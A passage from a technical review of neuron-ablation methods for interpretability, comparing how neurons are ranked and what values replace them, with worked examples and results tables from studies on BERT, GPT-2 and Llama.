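where p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The gradient is the rate at which log p changes with the neuron's value, so the product estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron. With a linear classification layer, the gradient equals the neuron's weight to the predicted class minus the average of its weights to all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron that supports every class equally therefore scores zero.

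### Three neurons on which the rankings disagree

Consider a news classifier with a linear classification layer and these three neurons:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on Sports articles | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Value on all other articles | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Classifier's weight to Sports | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Classifier's weight to each other class | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute activation on Sports | 8 | 1 | 3 |
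| Mean on Sports minus mean on the rest | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Value × gradient, when Sports has probability 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Margin lost on a Sports article when zeroed | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Mean absolute activation ranks A first, although A adds the same amount to all four logits and zeroing it changes no probability. The difference of means ranks C first because C separates Sports from the other classes most widely, but the classifier gives C no weight. A probe would also favour C over B, because it is trained only on the neurons' values and the class labels, and C's wider separation means it can distinguish Sports equally well with a smaller weight. Only the gradient score ranks B first, and B is the only one of the three neurons that the classifier uses to recognise Sports.

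The gradient score depends on which output the experimenter chooses. If they used the Sports logit instead of the log-probability, A would score 8 × 0.5 = 4 and B would score 2, so A would rank first again.

Gradients can also miss neurons that duplicate each other. In the earlier tanh example, where two neurons carried the same signal for World, the curve is almost flat at their combined value, so each neuron's value times its gradient is about 0.0003. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path:

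IG_j = (h_j − b_j) × average of ∂f/∂h_j as all values move together from b to h

Here f is the chosen output and b is a starting point, such as zero. In the tanh example, each neuron now scores about 2. The two scores add up to 4, the amount the World logit falls when we zero both neurons.

### Ablating from the top and from the bottom

Dalvi and colleagues compared the top and bottom of their rankings in LSTM networks, some trained to translate and others to predict the next word. For the probe ranking, the classes were properties of single words, such as parts of speech. After training the probe, they kept only the top or bottom neurons and set its other inputs to zero. They also trained new probes on the selected neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech in a translation model:

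| Neurons kept | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The large gap for the original probe is expected because the ranking is based on that probe's own weights. Retraining shrinks the gap, which shows that even the lowest-ranked neurons carry a good deal of information about parts of speech. Neither test altered the translation model, so they don't show which neurons the model uses.

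Dalvi and colleagues mainly used a different ranking when they zeroed neurons in the model itself. They trained three copies of each model on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, on the theory that every copy would learn what the task requires. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing the neurons ranked highest by variance, or by distance from the mean, did less damage than zeroing those ranked highest by correlation.

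Zeroing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech probe harmed translation less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. This is some evidence that the model uses the probe's neurons to translate. But BLEU scores the whole translation, so we can't tell from this result whether zeroing the neurons ranked highest for verbs would harm verbs more than nouns, which is the kind of selectivity a class ablation depends on.

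Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, extended the method to BERT and two other transformers. They chose the two penalties by searching for the highest value of

0.5 × (accuracy with top 20% − accuracy with bottom 20%) − 0.5 × (accuracy lost to the penalties)

The search selects for a wide gap between the top and bottom neurons, so finding that gap afterwards is weak evidence for the ranking. Durrani and colleagues also found that many different subsets of neurons carried the same information, so a neuron outside the top of the ranking may be as informative as one in it.

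### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking by how accurately a probe can classify using only the ranking's top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov object that this score mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate the two, they tried every ranking with both a linear probe and one that assumes each neuron's values follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). They also tried each ranking in reverse, as well as a random order. They tested 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as tense, number or gender, in multilingual BERT.

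In some combinations, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with its neurons in random or reversed order than the linear probe was with the neurons it ranked highest. Comparing only those accuracies would have made the reversed ranking look better. In other combinations, the Gaussian probe fitted the data poorly, and the linear probe was more accurate with a reversed ranking. The Gaussian probe also tended to memorise which label went with which word, which can raise accuracy without improving the ranking.

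Probe accuracy also does not show which neurons the model uses. To find out which ones it uses, Antverg and Belinkov altered neurons and checked which word the model produced. They could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, and 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, before errors increased. Beyond that point, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", then meaningless punctuation, instead of the same word with a different tense or gender. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first came closer to the intended change than zeroing the highest-ranked first.

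Moving the neurons towards another value of the attribute worked much better. To change masculine words to feminine, for example, they used

new h_j = h_j + α_j × (mean on feminine words − mean on masculine words)

The multiplier α_j was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and shrank to zero for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving 50 neurons chosen by the difference of means made the model produce the wrong word in 49% of cases. In 37% of all cases, only the word's gender was wrong. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking caused errors in 1% of cases and never changed only the gender.

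The size of the change may explain much of this difference. If a neuron averages 0.2 on masculine words and −0.2 on feminine ones, zeroing it moves a typical masculine value by 0.2, while a multiplier of 8 moves it by 3.2. So neither the failure of zeroing nor the success of the larger shift proves whether the model uses these neurons at their ordinary values. The task was also easy, because the input contained the word the model had to produce, and the model probably had a wide margin. A text classifier must infer the topic from a whole article, so the figure of 400 neurons may not apply to it.

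The moving experiment also gave a different order of merit from the probes. The table shows how often the model produced the right word with the wrong attribute at layer 12, and how many neurons Antverg and Belinkov had changed when the effect levelled off:

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
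| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

The difference of means usually trailed the other rankings in probe accuracy, but here it had the strongest effect on two of the three attributes and needed the fewest neurons on all three. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses, though it also caused more unintended errors. However, the test favours this ranking because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, the same quantity the ranking sorts by. The neurons it selects therefore get the largest shifts.

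### Agreement between rankings

Fan and colleagues also distrusted probe accuracy. A classifier they trained to recognise parts of speech from 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons reached 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% using neurons from four established rankings. No one can label the correct neurons for each concept in advance, so they proposed judging a ranking by how well it agrees with other rankings.

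They compared six methods: the difference of means, the Gaussian probe, three linear probes with different penalties, and a method that checks how often a neuron's high values coincide with the concept. The overlap of two lists of top neurons is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 50 that share 20 have an overlap of 0.25. A method's AvgOverlap score is its average overlap with all the other methods. For its NeuronVote score, they gave each neuron points for its position in the other methods' lists, built a consensus list from the points, and measured the method's overlap with that list. On BERT, the difference of means had the highest NeuronVote score, 0.532. The elastic-net probe scored 0.514, the Gaussian probe 0.169 and a random ranking 0.021.

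Agreement between methods helps show that a result doesn't depend on one method, but methods can agree on the wrong neurons. In the three-neuron example, the difference of means and the probe would both rank C highly, though the classifier doesn't use it. Methods also get higher agreement scores when the comparison includes similar methods. The elastic-net probe and a probe with only the λ₁ penalty shared up to 64% of their top neurons.

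Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the vote and that a method finding entirely different neurons would score badly. They consider the second problem unlikely in practice if the methods are diverse enough. But all six methods search for neurons whose values are related to a concept, and none measures how those neurons affect the model's output. The comparison did not include ablating the models, which could have exposed a mistake shared by the methods.

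*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) later compared the agreement between scoring methods with measured effects, using sentiment in GPT-2 Small. The experiment used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the hidden state as thousands of features, most of them inactive on any given text. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small network to predict sentiment from 116 of these features, then scored each feature with a one-step gradient method, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Rank correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

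Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each feature's value inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The scores correlated only weakly with the size of this change (0.20 to 0.28), and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction. The scores explained the small network's predictions, but the test measured GPT-2's, so part of the mismatch may come from information that only the small network used. Even so, agreement among the three methods did little to predict how GPT-2 would respond.

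A single method can also produce nearly the same ranking across samples of text and still be wrong about which parts of a model matter, as Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal*.

### Does the biggest drop favour large neurons?

Haider and colleagues compared three rankings directly by ablation on the Emotions dataset, zeroing the top 30% of neurons each time. The accuracy and confidence changes were:

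| Model | Ranking | Target accuracy | Target confidence | Others' accuracy | Others' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mean absolute activation | −0.735 | −0.739 | −0.103 | −0.103 |
| | Difference of means | −0.524 | −0.510 | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| | Probe weights | −0.052 | −0.036 | −0.018 | −0.049 |
| Llama | Mean absolute activation | −0.805 | −0.500 | −0.511 | −0.399 |
| | Difference of means | −0.751 | −0.292 | −0.751 | −0.272 |
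| | Probe weights | −0.177 | −0.145 | −0.169 | −0.096 |

They adopted mean absolute activation for their other experiments because it suppressed the target class most and harmed the other classes about as much as the other rankings did. The GPT-2 results support that choice. With mean absolute activation, the target class lost about seven times as much accuracy as the other classes, compared with six times for the difference of means and three times for the probe.

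Zeroing the same share of neurons can remove different amounts of the hidden state. Suppose three of ten neurons have the value 10 and the other seven have the value 1. Zeroing the three large ones removes 300 of the 307 units of squared length, while zeroing three small ones removes only 3. Ranking by mean absolute activation always selects the largest neurons, so its bigger drop may partly come from removing more of the hidden state. A fairer comparison would zero enough neurons under each ranking to cause the same loss on the target class, then compare the losses on the other classes. Haider and colleagues don't report this comparison for these three rankings.

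The probe may have the opposite bias. If two neurons carry different information that is equally important to its predictions, but one has values ten times as large, that neuron needs only a tenth of the weight. A ranking by weight can therefore put small-valued neurons first, and zeroing those removes little. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training would avoid this. The λ₁ penalty can also leave duplicates of a chosen neuron low in the ranking, where they are not ablated and continue to support the class. Either effect could help explain why GPT-2's target class lost only 5 points with the probe ranking. Testing the probe on rescaled values would show how much of the weakness comes from scale.

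Size can't fully explain GPT-2's results. As on IMDB, the much larger loss on the target class must come from neurons that are not on every class's list. The case for general damage is stronger in Llama, where the other emotions lost 51 points.

With the difference-of-means method, the target and the other classes in Llama both lost 0.751 of their accuracy on average. The formula Haider and colleagues print would explain this match, because it sums over all pairs of classes and so gives every target the same ranking. All six runs would then zero the same neurons, and a simple average over the runs would give the target and the other classes equal losses. GPT-2's losses of 0.524 and 0.086 are too far apart for that, so the GPT-2 runs probably used a separate ranking for each class. If so, the two models' results for this method are not comparable, and the Llama result is weak evidence of how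 well a class-specific version would work.

Shilov and colleagues provide better evidence on size, though they studied MLP units in next-token prediction, not hidden-state coordinates in classification. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about a million prompts and recorded the five highest-scoring units in each layer on each prompt. They searched for groups of units that repeatedly appeared together and tested them on other prompts. A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests in at least one layer. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while zeroing nearly all the layer's other MLP units had to preserve the prediction. Removing the group and those other units together also had to change the prediction, to rule out layers that hardly mattered.

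| How the units were scored | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Value × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Absolute value × size of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Absolute value alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Scoring units by absolute value worked no better than shuffling members between groups. The shuffled groups contained units that the value × gradient score had already selected, so they were not random sets. The experiment also tested whole groups, so it doesn't measure the damage from ablating each ranking's top units alone. Still, it is good evidence that absolute value alone is a poor guide to which MLP units matter for a particular prediction. Multiplying by the size of the outgoing weights hardly helped, probably because that measures how strongly a unit writes to the hidden state, not whether the change affects the prediction.

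Xin and colleagues ranked their LSTM's neurons using the model's own output weights, which none of the three rankings compared by Haider and colleagues does. In the GPT-2 experiment, ranking each neuron by its contribution to the correct label minus its contribution to the strongest rival would be close to Xin and colleagues' method, apart from the effect of the final LayerNorm. If this ranking produced as large a drop on the target class while zeroing fewer neurons, or neurons with smaller activations, it would show that ranking by mean absolute activation had selected many neurons the class did not need.

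## What to put in place of the neuron's value

Ablation replaces the neuron's value with another, and zero can be far from the values the neuron normally takes. Suppose a neuron is 8 on Sports articles and 4 on articles from the other three classes, so it averages 5 over a balanced test set. Its weight is 1 to Sports and 0 to every other class. Zeroing it lowers the Sports logit by 8 on a Sports article, but 5 of that is the neuron's average contribution across all topics, and only the remaining 3 reflect that this article is about sport. Replacing the value with 5 would lower the logit by only 3. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, makes the same distinction that replacing a component's output with its average removes only its variation, while zeroing removes the average too.

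If more layers follow the neuron, setting its value to zero can do a different kind of harm. During training those layers received values of about 4 to 8, so their response to a zero may have little to do with sport. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that a drop in accuracy combines. Deletion is the loss of the information about the text that the value carried to later layers. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value itself causes, either because later layers process the text as if it were a different one or because they receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

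The λ scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, with 1 at a unit's normal value and −1 at its value on the opposite statement, also shows how far from neutral a replacement is. If those two values are a and a′ and their midpoint is m, a replacement v lands at

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a unit's value is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 5, so the false statement's value is 1 below it and zero is 5 below it. If the model's response stayed linear that far out, setting the unit to zero would push the model towards "false" five times as hard as the false statement does. On the false statement, the same change strengthens the correct answer. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, which is rarely true of task-specialised units.

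### Four alternatives to zero

| Replacement | Value written | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron's whole contribution | Nothing |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a reference set of texts | Differences between texts | The average contribution |
| Resampled | The neuron's value on another text, chosen at random | Information about this text | The usual spread of values, but with information about the wrong text |
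| Peak | The neuron's most common value | Differences between texts | The contribution at its usual resting level |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | Differences between texts | Whichever constant contribution does the least harm |

A neuron's mean value can be far from its peak, the value it takes most often. A neuron that is 0 on 70% of texts and 10 on the rest has a peak of 0 and a mean of 3, a value it never takes.

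The reference set matters as much as the formula. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampled values delete the information that varies across the reference set and preserve whatever is constant in it. If the value of the neuron in the opening example is averaged over Sports articles alone, the mean is 8, and writing 8 into a Sports article changes nothing. An optimal constant fitted only to Sports articles would have the same problem. The reference set for an ablation by class therefore has to include the other classes.

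### Comparing zero with the mean

In December 2025, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. They used 67 points of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. On half of the pairs, they ranked hidden-state coordinates from all layers by how much their absolute values differed between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated the top 1% and tested the model on the other half. These are the average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

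| Replacement | Top-ranked 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

In five of the models, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Kryvosheieva and colleagues seem to have computed a single mean over all units in all layers, not one for each unit. In the five models where the methods agreed, mean activations were about 0.0001 or less, so both methods replaced a unit's value with practically the same number. GPT-2 XL is a more meaningful comparison because its mean activations often differ significantly from zero, and the two methods agreed only moderately there.

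The results for random units support the same conclusion. Under zeroing, the top-ranked units did 5.9 points more damage than random ones, but under mean ablation only 2.1 points more. If switching from zeroing to the mean hardly changed the random results in the five near-zero models, it must have added about 14 points of damage each in Gemma and GPT-2 XL. Much of that extra damage is probably disruption, because a single value shared by all units is unnatural for most of them. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for weights. Replacing damaged weights with the mean of their whole matrix, which was tiny, closely matched zeroing, while using row and column means made the generated text more variable.

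Some conclusions do not depend on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the values of the same 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with zeros, means, or values from a matched alternative input. With all three replacements, ablating the neurons chosen for a domain harmed performance in that domain more than ablating neurons chosen for other domains did.

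The choice of replacement value matters more in tests that keep a few components and replace everything else than in tests that remove only a few. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components that mattered for a prediction gave results within seven points of each other whether zeros, means or resampled values replaced them. Keeping only those components preserved 33% of predictions when zeros replaced the rest, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A repeat of Bau and colleagues' keep-only test on a text classifier should therefore include several replacements. The replacement value can also change how components rank. When Gong and colleagues ablated one head at a time to find backup heads in GPT-2 Small, the method scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means.

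*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zeroing. It therefore used zeros for its remaining experiments.

### Peak and optimal values

Two studies from 2024 looked for less disruptive constants. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed the peak value. They sort a neuron's values into narrow bins and write the middle of the fullest bin. They ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads, 10% more at each step, and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. With half of these neurons ablated, the results were:

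| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26.0% to 29.9% | 17.9% to 27.0% |

Replacing the neuron's value with its peak did best in both models, but in OPT its lead over the mean was about as large as the variation between random selections of neurons. Mistral's results varied less, so its ranking of the methods is more reliable. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the small gaps to most of these neurons centring on zero, which puts their zero, mean and peak close together. Resampling did far worse, perhaps partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text instead of ordinary passages.

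The ranking of the replacements also changed with the share of neurons ablated. In RoBERTa, the peak value preserved slightly more accuracy than the others when 50% of neurons were ablated, but at 90%, accuracy was 11.2% with zeroing, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak. Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons at random, so their results measure general damage and don't show whether a replacement makes class ablation more selective.

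Li and Janson instead search for the best constant. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original model's. No replacement chosen independently of the text can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might take, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. The optimal constant gives later layers no more information about the text than zero, the mean or a resampled value does, so any extra damage from those replacements must be spoofing.

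They measured this extra damage on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as substituting the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of the typical loss from zeroing did not come from lost information.

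As a check, Li and Janson also replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context natural. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from this test, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. News articles rarely have a near-identical counterpart in another class, which makes the optimal constant more attractive for classifiers. But these results cover whole heads and blocks on one task, and the share of spoofing could be very different for single neurons, especially in the last layer, where there is little later computation to disrupt.

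### Zeroing only part of a neuron's range

All of these methods overwrite the neuron on every text. Haider and colleagues developed range masking, which overwrites it only when its value looks typical of the target class. There is some reason to separate a neuron's values by range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that texts producing lower activations are often very different from those producing the highest ones.

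For each chosen neuron, Haider and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values on the target class's training articles. They set values between μ − τσ and μ + τσ to zero, with τ = 2.5, and leave values outside this band unchanged. If the neuron's values are normally distributed, the band contains 98.76% of its values for the target class. The assumption is reasonable because, in Llama, between 91% and almost 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, passed a test for being close to a normal distribution.

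Suppose a neuron averages 4 on Sports articles and 1 on Business articles, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The Sports band runs from 1.5 to 6.5. Range masking zeroes the neuron on almost 99% of Sports articles but only 31% of Business articles. If the Business mean were 3, range masking would zero the neuron on 93% of Business articles and would hardly differ from ordinary ablation. The two means must be nearly five standard deviations apart for the masking to zero the neuron on only 1% of Business articles.

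On many real neurons, the classes overlap much more than that. Haider and colleagues compared pairs of AG-News classes on each neuron and found an overlap of less than a quarter in 52% of the comparisons in BERT, 23% in GPT-2 and 18% in Llama. On Emotions, 42% of Llama's comparisons had an overlap of more than three quarters. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that range masking cannot completely separate the classes.

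The target class lost about as much accuracy under range masking as when they zeroed the same neurons on every article, but the other classes usually lost less:

| Model | Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, band | Others, whole neuron | Others, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | −0.271 | −0.261 | +0.012 | +0.013 |
| | Emotions | −0.291 | −0.279 | +0.013 | +0.014 |
| | DBPedia-14 | −0.028 | −0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
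| GPT-2 | AG-News | −0.871 | −0.849 | −0.155 | −0.063 |
| | Emotions | −0.735 | −0.737 | −0.103 | −0.044 |
| | DBPedia-14 | −0.810 | −0.782 | −0.154 | −0.015 |
| Llama | AG-News | −0.934 | −0.935 | −0.660 | −0.484 |
| | Emotions | −0.795 | −0.797 | −0.696 | −0.594 |
| | DBPedia-14 | −0.992 | −0.986 | −0.912 | −0.663 |

The clearest improvement was in GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, where the other classes' loss of accuracy fell from 0.154 to 0.015. BERT's other classes already lost no accuracy, but on AG-News their loss of confidence fell from 0.074 to 0.009. In Llama, the other classes still lost at least 48 points. On the two-class datasets, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 3 points.

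The improvement was larger when Llama predicted the next word or symbol in ordinary text. Across the 13 single words and symbols, the target lost 72 points and the others lost 8. Ablating whole neurons lowered the target by 71 points and the others by 30.

Range masking sometimes did more harm than ablating whole neurons. With GPT-2 on AG-News, confidence on the other classes fell by 0.223 under range masking and by 0.163 under whole-neuron ablation. Most of this came from two targets. When the target was Sci/Tech, the other classes lost 0.510 of confidence under range masking and only 0.037 under whole-neuron ablation. At layer 10 of GPT-2 on Emotions, the target lost 53 points and the other classes lost 23 under range masking. Whole-neuron ablation zeroed more values there, but the losses were smaller, at 43 and 14 points.

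Spoofing could explain why zeroing fewer values does more damage. For an article from another class, range masking zeroes only some of the chosen neurons, and this mixture may be more unusual input for the rest of the model than zeros in all of them. Li and Janson would also class range masking as partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the text. Their argument about optimal constants does not cover range masking, and the pattern of zeros can carry information about the article.

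### Changing the width of the band

Haider and colleagues varied τ for GPT-2 on AG-News. These are the accuracies after ablation:

| τ | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.902 | 0.945 |
| 1.2 | 0.730 | 0.934 |
| 2.4 | 0.613 | 0.931 |
| 3.0 | 0.597 | 0.923 |
| 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.880 |

Accuracy on the target class stops falling at a τ of about 2.4, where it is about 0.60 and the band contains almost all of that class's values. Widening the band beyond that mainly hurts the other classes, which supports a setting near 2.5. In the main GPT-2 experiment, however, accuracy on the target class fell to about 0.10 at a τ of 2.5. The two experiments must have used different settings, perhaps a different share of neurons, but the paper does not explain the gap.

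They also checked what each method did to Llama's general abilities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 7, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Neurons chosen for | Perplexity, whole neuron | Perplexity, band | MMLU, whole neuron | MMLU, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
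| None (baseline) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| AG-News | 12.8 | 8.0 | 0.510 | 0.533 |
| Emotions | 11.6 | 8.1 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| DBPedia-14 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 0.507 | 0.535 |

The difference in perplexity is large, but the MMLU scores are all within 3 points of one another, so they are weaker evidence that range masking preserves general knowledge.

### Softer replacements, with and without the band

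Haider and colleagues tried three alternatives to zero in Llama. Mean replacement writes the neuron's average value on Wikipedia text. Dampening multiplies the value by a fixed factor α between 0 and 1. Adaptive dampening, which is their own method, works only inside the band and multiplies a value x by

0.5 × |x − μ| / 2.5σ

A value at the centre of the band becomes zero, and a value at the edge keeps half its size. This is meant to suppress the values most typical of the target class and to shrink values near the edges less, since other classes are more likely to overlap there.

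These are simple averages over the 14 classes of DBPedia-14, so the zeroing figures differ slightly from the trimmed averages given earlier:

| Replacement | Applied to | Target accuracy | Others' accuracy | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whole neuron | −0.98 | −0.90 | 5.2 |
| Zero | Band | −0.98 | −0.66 | 0.9 |
| Mean | Whole neuron | −0.94 | −0.63 | 7.9 |
| Mean | Band | −0.94 | −0.41 | 0.5 |
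| Dampening | Whole neuron | −0.71 | −0.32 | 3.2 |
| Dampening | Band | −0.70 | −0.23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | Band | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0.5 |

Replacing a neuron's value with the mean instead of zero protected the other classes about as much as adding the band did. On whole neurons, using the mean reduced the other classes' loss from 90 to 63 points and weakened the effect on the target class by only 4 points. A good part of the damage to the other classes therefore came from the choice of zero.

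Perplexity, however, rose more under whole-neuron mean replacement than under zeroing. With neurons chosen for AG-News, the rise was between 20.7 and 23.3 for mean replacement and 5.8 for zeroing. The normalisation step after the ablation may contribute to this difference, because zeroing the most active neurons lets the remaining signals grow, while holding those neurons at a large constant value does not. The comparison between zeroing and mean replacement is less exact on AG-News than on DBPedia-14, because the unaltered model gave World articles a mean probability of 0.936 in one AG-News experiment and 0.718 in the other.

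The paper gives two values for the dampening factor, which is the fraction of a neuron's value that remains after fixed dampening. The text says 0.5, but the caption of the results table says 0.125. The results fit 0.125 better, because fixed dampening had almost the same effect on the target class as adaptive dampening, which leaves about 15% of a typical target value when the values are bell-shaped.

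Haider and colleagues conclude that adaptive dampening gives the best balance. It did the least harm to the other classes, but it also removed less of the target, and two of the 14 classes lost only about 24 points when targeted. The fairest comparison is with fixed dampening inside the band, which had nearly the same effect on the target but lowered the other classes by 4 more points.

The last trial applied range masking to features from sparse autoencoders, on DBPedia-14 with the model Gemma-2-2B. Zero is a natural replacement for these features, because most of them are already at zero on any given text. Haider and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10% of a class's training texts and ablated the most active fifth, which came to 81 features in an autoencoder with about 16,000 and 59 in one with about 65,000. In the smaller autoencoder, range masking reduced the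 other classes' loss of accuracy from 0.169 under full ablation to 0.140, and the rise in perplexity from 9.5 to 1.0. In the larger one, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 0.175 to 0.098 and the rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 0.3, while confidence in the target class fell by about 0.24 with either method. Haider and colleagues infer that even these features mix related concepts.

### Does the band encode the class?

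Range masking could spare the other classes even if the neurons have no special role in the target class. Suppose a classifier needs a certain set of neurons to classify any article, so that zeroing them ruins accuracy on every class. Zeroing them only on Sports articles would ruin accuracy on Sports and leave the labels of all other articles unchanged. That result would meet Haider and colleagues' definition of a perfect ablation, although the neurons are no more important to Sports than to Business.

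Range masking is similar, but it selects articles by their neuron values instead of their labels. With 384 neurons like the one in the worked example, a Sports article would lose about 379 and a Business article about 119. The Business article would probably fare better even if the neurons had nothing to do with either topic.

Several of the paper's results fit this objection. Raising τ from 2.4 to 4.5 hardly changes the mask on target articles but makes it zero more values on other articles, and only those other articles lose much accuracy. In GPT-2, masking whole neurons caused a sudden collapse, while range masking degraded performance smoothly, even when it covered all the neurons and their ranking no longer mattered.

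In a third case, a comparison with another method, Haider and colleagues applied range masking to all 3,072 coordinates of Llama's layer 14, with τ set to 1. On AG-News, the target class lost 93 points and the other classes lost 30. This was more selective than the main Llama experiment, which masked only the top 30% of ranked neurons, but the two experiments also used different layers and band widths.

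The mask can treat classes differently only if the neurons' values differ between classes, but that doesn't show that the classifier uses the difference. Haider and colleagues do not discuss this objection. Their closest evidence comes from using the language model Gemini Pro to pick out themes in articles from different parts of a band. For neuron 1525 in Llama, articles near the middle of the Sci/Tech band were about core technology, and those near the top mixed technology with business. This too shows that the value varies with the topic, not that Llama relies on it to choose a label.

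The objection also applies to a later method from the same group. Fereidouni and colleagues suppress a value strongly where it clearly belongs to the target class and weakly where classes overlap. That should reduce the damage to other classes, but it also makes the suppression depend more on the article's class.

A control with a matched mask would help settle the question. For each article, the experimenter would count the chosen neurons whose values fall inside the band, then zero the same number of chosen neurons at random. If a Business article has 119 values in the Sports band, the control zeroes a random 119 of the 384 chosen neurons. If Business loses no more accuracy under the control than under range masking, then range masking hurt Business less only because it zeroed fewer neurons. If Business loses more under the control, the values outside the band mattered more to it, as Haider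 and colleagues' account predicts.

To test whether the effect is specific to the target class, the experimenter could apply each article's pattern of zeros to other neurons with similarly large values. If the classifier does just as badly on Sports articles, the chosen neurons were not specific to Sports. A more direct test would set the chosen neurons to their typical Sports values while the classifier processes Business articles. If the band encodes Sports for the classifier, the Sports logit should rise relative to the others.

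## Controls that separate a class effect from general damage

Zeroing thousands of neurons will probably change some of a classifier's answers, whichever neurons they are. A drop on the target class means little unless the experimenter knows what zeroing other neurons would have done. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published an unusually thorough set of such comparisons in their study of cognitive impairment. Their models had only two classes, "healthy" and "impaired", so any shift in the decision boundary would look class-specific. They therefore could not use the score on the other class as a control, and instead compared their chosen neurons with other neurons.

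### Random neurons and equally active neurons

MLP units were ranked by how much more often they were active on one class than on the other. The ranking used 15 recordings per class that the unaltered model had classified correctly and with some confidence. The top 0.5% of units for each class formed a set, giving 24 sets across five models and several kinds of input (speech, or speech with a transcript).

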